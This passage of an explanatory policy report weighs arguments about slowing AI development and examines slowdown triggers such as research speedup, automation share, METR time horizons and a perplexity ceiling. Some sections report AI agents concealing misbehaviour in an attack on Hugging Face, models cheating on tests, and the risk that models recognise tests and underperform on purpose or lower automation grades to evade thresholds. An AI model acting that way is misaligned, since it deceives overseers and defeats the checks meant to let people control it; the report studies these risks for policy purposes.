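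The 2026 note tentatively ranks an international project above the other feasible options, though concentrated power remains one of the main concerns. The 2024 note also describes arrangements between a full merger and open competition. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with private companies to adapt and sell. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI. A government could then slow all of them without giving any one a monopoly.

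## The case that slowing down raises the risk

Some people oppose a slowdown because they think a one-sided or badly designed one would make a catastrophe more likely. AI researcher Nora Belrose gave an early statement of this view in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), written a few months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

She opposes a pause for two independent reasons. Governments probably could not get every country to take part, and a partial pause would do harm. Wider participation would ease that concern but add to her second, that the institutions needed to enforce a pause in every country could become a permanent tyranny.

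Belrose also puts the burden of proof on those who want a pause, because governments don't pause most new technologies. One reader replied that most technologies have practically no chance of causing a catastrophe. That is a fair answer to her argument about the burden of proof, but it does not show that a pause would help.

### Losing the lead to less careful developers

The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a weakly enforced pause. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, the blogger Scott Alexander explains that careless companies could use the pause to catch up while the careful ones make no progress on their models. The same would happen between countries if the United States paused and China did not.

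The harm from this depends on the size of the lead and on who takes it over. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, a one-year American halt would use up the whole lead. The argument also assumes that the new leader would be less careful or use its power worse. Amodei accepts this about China. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* quotes him as saying that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world.

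He proposes protecting the lead and then using some of it to improve safety. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that tighter export controls would keep the United States ahead and give its companies room to develop models more carefully. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants better protection against the theft of models and against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

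In September, the blogger Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China was too far behind for the West to lose its lead by pacing. That is harder to argue now. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index of model performance. The true gap may be wider, because Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have much more capable unreleased models.

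Export controls, which let the United States slow down alone, may also make it harder to agree with China on a joint slowdown. China's government called the September appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described them as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### The Trump administration's refusal

President Trump has made the American lead in AI his main reason for refusing a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He called the fear of robots taking over the world a hoax. He has also argued that winning would itself help address the risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).

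Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has made a more careful case, arguing that not being first increases both known and unknown risks, particularly from America's adversaries, and that being first will make it easier to deal with them (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). He rejected a pause in September because other countries were continuing to develop AI (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force in October.

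Clayton's argument is strongest when the danger comes from a hostile state with better AI, and much weaker when it comes from the leader's own systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and OpenAI's lead did not prevent the attack. A developer or government can use a lead to gain time to fix such faults, but only if it is willing to let the lead shrink while it does so.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects mainly to compulsion. In August he called a proposed regulator that would test models before release a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for approval, as aircraft and medicines do for years, and that "China's gonna win". A backlog is a real risk, but these comparisons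 do not show how long a regulator supervising only a handful of companies would take. Congress could also set deadlines for the regulator's decisions.

Sacks does not object to companies slowing down by their own choice. He wrote in September that if AI companies' unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported their decision to be responsible, but they should stop pretending to need anyone else's permission. He added that they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Mark Zuckerberg argues similarly in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and says Meta delayed its Muse agent without asking its competitors to do the same.

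Liability gives a company reason to prevent harm it could be made to pay for. It gives less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company is worth, since the company can't lose more than it has. The incentive is therefore weakest for the accidents that most worry supporters of a slowdown.

Trump has acknowledged a need for some regulation but has not said what it should contain. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a federal role. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) says the group has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to examine cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Sacks co-chairs the council.

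### The jump when a pause ends

A pause could also make AI progress more sudden. Suppose governments stop all frontier training for two years, but the computing power available for training keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. When the pause ends, developers can use 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as much as before. Without the pause, they would have reached that level through a series of intermediate models and could have found faults in each, but now they can reach it in one step. People call the computing power that builds up during a pause an overhang.

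Belrose considers large jumps in capability between AI systems the source of almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI. If each system is only a little stronger than the last, researchers can use well-tested models to help them check the new one. After a large jump, the new model may be too capable for researchers to correct.

Her own figures imply a smaller jump over two years. She expects the computing power a given sum can buy to double every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. The 2.5-fold rate in the example is higher because it assumes companies also buy more chips. The table shows, for each rate, how many times more computing power would be available after a pause.

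| Length of pause | Same spending on better chips | Total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 6.3 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 98 times |

Companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, so the real figure could fall between the two columns.

Six times the computing power would not make a model six times as capable. Belrose herself stresses this when she argues that AI will advance gradually if governments leave it alone, because each further gain in ability takes much more computing than the last. These diminishing returns would also make the jump after a pause smaller than the table suggests. Developers would not have to make the whole jump at once, although competition would push them to.

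Governments could avoid the jump with a cap that rises gradually. If they let the largest permitted training run grow 2.5-fold a year after the two-year pause, developers would remain two years behind where they would otherwise have been, and each step would be no bigger than before the pause. But the data centres would always hold 6.25 times as much computing power as the rules allowed, so governments would have to enforce the cap indefinitely, and anyone who broke it could make the whole jump immediately.

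Belrose replies that even a phased return would make the computing power legally available for training grow faster than it would have without a pause. That is true if the cap is meant to catch up to the level expected without a pause. To close the gap in four years, the cap in this example would have to rise almost 4-fold a year. A cap that never catches up avoids the problem but would have to be enforced permanently.

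Governments could instead limit chips, as the MIRI draft treaty would, so that no extra computing power accumulated. Belrose thinks this is politically much harder because consumer electronics and science also depend on better hardware. Overhang could also still build up under such a limit, because researchers may keep finding more efficient training methods. At the rate the MIRI draft assumes, two years of such progress would make each chip nine times as effective for training. Combined with the growth in computing power in the example, the jump would be about 56-fold. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against a halt that covers only large training runs than against pacing, which never stops progress and so lets little overhang build up.

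### Whether safety research needs new models

Researchers improve a complex system by testing it, finding what goes wrong and trying again. Belrose feared that a pause would break this cycle by confining them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general AI system to experiment on. In her view, their largely theoretical work did very little good and may have misled the field.

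The years before researchers had anything like a general AI system to study are a poor guide to a pause today. A halt now would leave them with every model that already exists, so its usefulness for research depends on how much they can still learn from those models.

In 2023, Belrose and Amodei would both have said that safety researchers had little to learn from studying the models of the time, though for different reasons. Belrose thought GPT-4 was already well behaved, while Amodei thinks those models were too weak to misbehave in ways worth studying. By September 2026, he was calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Researchers can now study faults like those in the Hugging Face attack directly instead of speculating about them.

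This is a good answer to Belrose for a slowdown of a year or two. It is weaker for a halt of ten or twenty years, because some faults may appear only in more capable models and researchers will eventually have less to learn from existing models. Amodei's image can also support a temporary halt, because researchers don't urgently need the next model if they can gain almost endless insight from today's.

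Belrose has a further argument that applies to any restriction on research. She thinks alignment and capability are almost inseparable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, made them both better behaved and more useful. A ban on better training methods would therefore stop some safety work, and officials would have to approve the rest project by project. An exemption for safety work, like the one in Amodei's waiting period, reduces this problem but makes the rule easier to evade.

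Her case also depends on optimism about ordinary development. Developers can read and change every number inside a model, which no parent can do with a child's brain. She concludes that training would almost surely weaken any secret plan to do harm. A commenter on Belrose objected that nobody can yet distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in situations resembling its training. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this objection, since extensively trained agents still concealed their misbehaviour. However, they were trying to score well on a test, not plotting against people.

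### Work that moves into secrecy or to other countries

Restrictions may also drive research out of sight. Belrose expects some developers in a country that has paused to train models illegally on chips abroad, presumably with less attention to safety than law-abiding companies. The least cautious researchers would take jobs with foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would try to attract them with investment, hoping to leap ahead. Law-abiding companies would look for loopholes, for example by building a model with too few parameters to fall under the rules but using those parameters more efficiently.

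Much of this is plausible, but frontier training still takes thousands of specialised chips, so anyone moving a project abroad needs a country that has enough of them and will allow their use. Export controls would reduce the number of such countries, and an international agreement would reduce it further. The most likely result of a one- or two-year pause is that existing foreign developers gain ground, which is the lost-lead problem again. A longer pause would leave more time to build large secret projects.

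AI development is not very open now, even without the slowdown that critics fear would drive it into secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep strong models to themselves and have sometimes disclosed pauses only weeks later. A rule covering only public releases would encourage more of this, but one that also covered internal use and placed outside evaluators in the companies would let outsiders see more than they do today, at least in companies that obeyed it.

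### Enforcement as a path to tyranny

Belrose argues that enforcing a worldwide pause would require a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. She considers such tyranny an existential catastrophe, so she thinks even a pause that prevented dangerous AI might not be worth it. She also fears that participating countries would be tempted to attack those that did not join. The "Protective Actions" in MIRI's draft treaty would provide for such attacks.

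The amount of policing depends on what governments prohibit and for how long. Inspectors can watch a few hundred very large data centres without much effect on ordinary people. The MIRI draft would also cover clusters only slightly larger than 16 H100 chips. If prices fell as fast as Belrose expects, the price of that much capacity would fall from about $500,000 in 2025 to $31,000 after ten years and $2,000 after twenty. Inspectors would then have to monitor machines that a household could buy. Governments could prevent this by restricting research into better chips, as the draft proposes, but they would then have to watch more researchers.

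Supporters of a treaty can reply that nuclear inspection covers hundreds of sites without a world government. The MIRI draft would not create one either, since the United States and China would both keep a veto. The vetoes make tyranny less likely, but they also make the treaty easier to block. A long ban on research and small clusters would still be much more intrusive than nuclear inspection.

The risk of tyranny also exists without a slowdown. A company or state that won the race to superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone else, and much of the criticism of merging developers into one project rests on the same fear. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who supports pacing, warns against concentrating oversight in a handful of companies. Belrose would have to show that the enforcers of a slowdown are more likely to seize permanent power than the winner of an unrestrained race, but her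 essay does not compare the two.

The US government can already stop some models. In June 2026, the White House blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks, according to The Straits Times. It used export-control law because no law specifically covered AI safety. Critics such as Le Pogam ask who would keep the officials in check, which is a fair question about any such power. But a new law with published standards and a right of appeal could constrain officials more than the improvised use of an old one.

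### Other dangers that AI might reduce

Advanced AI might help prevent pandemics, repair vulnerable software or defend against hostile AI. If so, delaying it would leave people exposed to these dangers for longer. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. There is already some evidence that AI is useful for defense. Parekh notes that Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding the 18,000 security issues that the company fixed in its systems.

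Whether a delay raises the total risk of catastrophe depends on how much it reduces the risk from AI and how much other risk builds up in the meantime. Suppose the dangers that more advanced AI could remove carry a 0.2 per cent chance of global catastrophe each year. A two-year delay then adds about 0.4 percentage points of risk. If the delay lets researchers reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent, total risk falls. If that chance was only 1 per cent to begin with, the delay would have to remove 40 per cent of it to keep total risk from rising. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them well. People would also die during the delay from diseases that AI might have cured sooner, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes these deaths in his analysis of timing.

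Supporters of a slowdown can reply that a pause in training new models would leave existing ones available for defensive work, including those that found Anthropic's security issues. More capable AI would also increase some of the dangers it might help reduce, because a model that can design a vaccine may be able to help someone design a pathogen. The argument that slowing down raises the risk is therefore strongest against a delay that also holds back narrow defensive tools, and for people who think the risk from AI itself is small.

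### If every party took part

Each argument gains or loses force as more developers and countries join a slowdown.

| Argument | One developer or country slows | Several leading developers or allied countries slow | Every capable party slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careless take the lead | Strong | Strong if outsiders are close behind | Fails unless someone cheats |
| Progress jumps when a pause ends | Weak, because others keep advancing | Strong against a training halt | Strong against a training halt, weak against pacing |
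| Safety research lacks new models | Weak, because others keep building them | Moderate against a long halt | Strong against a long halt |
| Work moves into secrecy or abroad | Moderate | Strong | Limited to secret projects, but grows as chips get cheaper |
| Enforcement leads to tyranny | Weak if the slowdown is voluntary | Moderate | Strongest |
| Other dangers last longer | Weak, because others keep advancing | Moderate | Strongest |

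The dominant argument against slowing down in American politics is that China would take the lead. It is weakest against an agreement that China keeps. China's government has rejected a slowdown so far, so for now the argument applies to most of what the United States could do. Trump also claims that the fears are a hoax and that winning will help address the risks, which would be reasons to refuse even if China agreed.

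If everyone takes part, the remaining arguments are strongest against a long halt with intrusive enforcement and weakest against a modest slowdown in which new models keep appearing and safety work continues. Even a modest slowdown would need enforcement and would somewhat prolong other dangers.

Belrose warns against comparing an ideal slowdown with the present, because governments would enact something clumsier. They might leave out hardware, exempt the wrong projects or turn the end of the pause into a partisan fight. Even some signatories of the July letter share this concern. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam hopes the new powers will not become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than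 good.

Sawyer signed anyway because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. The Straits Times expects American policymakers to act only after a serious incident, such as an attack on infrastructure or a financial institution. Rules written in the days after such an attack are more likely to have the faults Belrose describes than rules prepared beforehand.

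## Deciding when to brake: how the trigger is defined and measured

A slowdown rule written before an emergency must have a trigger that people can observe while they still have time to act. Developers and researchers have suggested basing the trigger on the speed of research, the share of research that AI leads, the length of task a model can complete, the full automation of a researcher's job, or how accurately a model predicts text.

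### The speed of research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Since July 2026, this threshold has had two conditions (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the speedup plausibly comes from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

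In early November, Anthropic wrote in its flotation filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its study of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's best estimate is a doubling, but on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores the speedup is 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports. A numerical threshold therefore needs a rule for handling uncertainty. On the index figures, a company that acts as soon as 2 is a plausible value would have acted already, one that acts when its best estimate reaches 2 would be about to act, and one that waits until the whole interval lies above 2 might need many more months of data.

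The result also depends on the baseline, which in METR's case may have been unusually slow. An index rise of 28 points a year is twice as fast as a baseline of 14 points a year, but only about 1.6 times as fast as one of 18. The choice of index matters too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index differs from that of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and long, independent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's.

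Frequent releases can also look like faster progress. To guard against this, Epoch AI selects its data in four ways and fits eight growth curves to each selection. Its broad conclusions are the same across all four selections.

The second condition is ambiguous in a close case. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, as METR guesses, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic could say that the doubling plausibly comes from AI, or it could require AI alone to double the pace.

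OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places a model at its High level if the model's impact is roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level requires much more. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by making a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. The framework calls the second test a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before a model met the test.

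### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The company introduced it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded the degree of automation.

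The grades run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper ones. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and deploy it without human involvement. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

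A law could require a slowdown when the share of research work that AI leads passes, say, 50 per cent, but this share is a poor guide to how fast research is moving. Suppose AI finishes its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. An AI share of 26 per cent would make research 1.35 times as fast, 50 per cent would make it twice as fast, and 90 per cent would make it ten times as fast. A rise from 80 to 90 per cent would double the pace, while a rise from 20 to 30 per cent would increase it by only about 14 per cent. The most dangerous acceleration could therefore come from a fairly small rise in a share that is already high.

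Under the same assumptions, the tasks that Claude leads cannot account for a doubling by themselves. Most of the speedup would have to come from work that people and Claude do together, which agrees with what Anthropic told METR.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that any measure of the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes what work a company does. For example, researchers may start running thousands of minor experiments they would never have attempted by hand. Claude's share of the work would rise even if the researchers learned little from these experiments. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses: the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

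### Task length and full automation

METR's time horizon measures what a model can do on its own. METR gives the model tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it. It then fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

A model's measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. It would therefore have met a four-hour threshold at the first rate but not at the second. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80 per cent figure as more useful for deciding how much work people can hand over without checking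 it.

Todd would choose this measure if he could have only one, because its tasks resemble the work that could start a feedback loop. He also mentions a reason to expect the horizon to grow faster and faster. A model that has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks that take several weeks should also manage tasks that take several months.

However, the horizon has largely stopped working as a trigger. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Anthropic reports that within months Claude Mythos Preview had reached "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Nobody could have used those tasks to tell whether a later model had passed a threshold of 40 hours, roughly a working week. Anthropic's own tests have had the same problem. According to a thread quoted by LessWrong user wunan,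 one of the company's model reports described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation.

Full automation of a researcher's job is easier to picture than any of these numbers, and it is close to what OpenAI means by Critical. But models may do most parts of the job years before they can do the last. A developer that waits for AL5 in every part of its work would not brake at any point during partial automation.

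### Pachocki's perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the November essay on which OpenAI based its proposed ceiling, Pachocki suggests a measure that does not depend on tasks at all. Developers begin by pretraining a model to predict text. Software divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate log-perplexity, the developer takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens in a test text:

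log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of their training data. The table shows the values Pachocki gives and the abilities he associates with them. The two middle columns follow from the formula, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

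| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37 per cent | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40 per cent | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 (recent models) | Below 2.2 | Above 45 per cent | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47 per cent | Answers to open mathematical problems |
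| 0.68 to 0.7 (future models) | 2.0 | 50 to 51 per cent | Further large changes, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing it is having a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He argues that ordinary tests become less informative as models improve, while progress in pretraining stays informative. The measure also works whether people or AI make the improvements. That matters to him because he thinks AI could quickly discover many better pretraining methods as soon as 2027. He attributes OpenAI's steep gains in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation.

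He concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses. Developers use different training data and test texts, so their models' scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not measure improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve, because part of any text is unpredictable.

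The lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's code is unknown, which makes it hard to space out a series of limits. Suppose it is 0.6. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.97 would remove about 5 per cent of the avoidable error, while one from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 20 per cent. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so equally spaced limits could permit increasingly large jumps in ability.

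Prediction error is hard to compare between developers partly because they divide text into tokens differently. If a model's total prediction error on a document is 200, its average error per token is 0.8 when the document is divided into 250 tokens, but the same model averages 1.0 when the document is divided into 200 longer ones. Averaging over characters could correct for this, but not for differences in training data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no other laboratory's figures are available. Neither Pachocki's essay nor the press report cited by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) mentions any other developer agreeing to the idea.

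### What a perplexity ceiling would have missed

OpenAI's published scores allow a test of the proposal on past models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being released almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training done after pretraining.

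If developers had agreed in 2023 on a ceiling slightly better than GPT-4's score, it would have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 worried few people, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it was widely seen as disappointing and that GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5 had. The ceiling would have allowed the reasoning models, which did most to make AI useful for research.

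OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that this test's scores may not correct for the change. If they don't, GPT-5.2 may predict text better than its score suggests. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. Even so, Pachocki concedes the main point, that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without improving their perplexity.

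The measure may work better now, since pretraining has improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onwards. It could still help as one of several triggers, particularly for the rush of pretraining discoveries that Pachocki fears. But nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, as Yudkowsky remarked in response to the essay. Developers who set a limit of 0.7 would therefore not know which abilities they were ruling out.

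### What happens while people measure

Triggers tend to rely on data about models that developers finished some time ago. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic reported its own speedup in the autumn of 2026 as 1.5 times or more and then as about 1.7 times, and METR's analysis raised the benchmark figure to 1.9, all within about six weeks. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic had completed three such models between July and October, so anyone looking only at public releases would have underestimated the pace.

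Careful measurement also takes time. METR began work at Anthropic on 12 August and published on 5 November, almost three months later. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 (2^(3/4)) in three months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, half METR's original estimate of seven. The table shows how much task length grows during a delay.

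| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |

The right-hand column matters most for an intelligence explosion, since models improve more during the same three-month delay as progress speeds up. Rule-makers can allow for a known delay by setting the threshold lower. If they think models become dangerous when they can do 40-hour tasks, and they expect a three-month delay and a four-month doubling time, they should act when models can do tasks of about 24 hours. This works only if they can predict the doubling time, which is what is most likely to change.

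Anthropic's wording partly avoids the problem because the company can act on a speedup it expects. But an expectation is easier to dispute than an observation, and forecasters have been wrong about this speedup. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

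### Developers that score themselves

The company that would have to slow down usually takes the measurements. METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The company's February report had relied on largely private evidence to conclude that the risks from automated research were low enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey among that evidence. METR thought the survey offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

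Better surveys may not solve this, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported also applies to their individual work, not the company's pace, so a trigger based on it could go off far too early.

Controlled experiments have also run into trouble. As people depend more on AI, it becomes harder to find out how they would work without it. In August 2025, METR began a second study of how much AI speeds up programmers, with 10 people from its first study and 47 new ones, all paid $50 an hour. METR (2026) reported in February 2026 that the programmers and tasks with the most to gain from AI may have dropped out, so the true speedup could be much higher than the measured one. METR decided to redesign the study.

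Companies have reasons to overstate their measurements, which may impress investors, or to understate them, which may postpone a burdensome duty. OpenAI calls its own measurements preliminary and wants the law to require all developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures, but for now it still interprets its own threshold. After METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a separate company analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

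### Models that recognise tests

A test of ability is a reliable trigger only if the model does its best. A model that recognised a test could deliberately do badly to stay below the threshold. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how the company had trained and tested the model. The review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

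The method works only while models reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. Pachocki expects that as models approach a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.7, they will get better at recognising tests and current methods of checking their alignment will become less effective. Tests of ability would then become less reliable just when he expects the next large change.

Some triggers are less exposed to this problem. Perplexity compares a model's predictions directly with a text, before the developer has trained the model to pursue tasks. A record of how quickly a company actually improves its products would be hard for one model to falsify. Anthropic's 2x test offers less protection than it seems, because Anthropic estimates that pace from benchmark scores. The R&D Automation Index is also vulnerable, because a model could hide its growing role by lowering the grades it gives, although nobody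 has reported this happening.

### False alarms and misses

Setting the trigger earlier reduces misses but produces more false alarms. Suppose a false alarm, which means slowing down unnecessarily, does harm *F*, and a miss, which means failing to slow down when it was necessary, does harm *M*. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, slowing down has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, a developer should slow down at a probability of about 5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the two are equally harmful.

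Much of the disagreement about triggers is about how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do. Yudkowsky and Soares think a miss would be fatal, so even a small probability justifies stopping. Trump and Sacks stress the harm of a false alarm, and Amodei in effect regards the 2023 letter as a false alarm.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the trigger sets off. An outside review or a two-week wait is far less disruptive than an open-ended halt, so much weaker evidence can justify it. A sensible rule might, for example, require a review when the speedup reaches 1.5 times, and a halt only at a much higher level or when a review finds serious faults. Frequent false alarms would still do harm, because companies and officials might start to ignore the alarm.

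Using several triggers together also changes the balance between missed dangers and false alarms. Three independent measures might each miss a real danger 30 per cent of the time and give a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. If any one of them is enough to start a slowdown, the chance of a miss falls to about 3 per cent, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 27 per cent. The real measures are not independent. A speedup estimate and an automation index that both come from the same company's private records could easily be wrong together, so adding perplexity or an outside test would help more than another internal survey.

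## Whether limits on computing power can restrain a software-driven explosion

Computing power is the easiest input to AI for a government to limit. Inspectors can count the thousands of expensive chips that a frontier training run needs, and only a few companies can make them. A compute cap also takes effect before training starts. Most policy proposals therefore focus on hardware, according to *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). Amodei, however, prefers capability thresholds.

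But developers can also make AI better without more chips, by improving its software. Software here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, data, model design and the tools around the model. In a software-driven explosion, AI researchers would improve the software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson warn that measures based on compute would then quickly go out of date for the leading developers.

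### Three kinds of cap

A government could cap the compute in a single training run, in everything one project does, or in the whole world.

A cap on single training runs is the simplest limit to write, but it covers only a small part of the work, because developers try out ideas in many smaller runs before a final one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Better models also do not always need larger runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI put more work into training a smaller model after pretraining.

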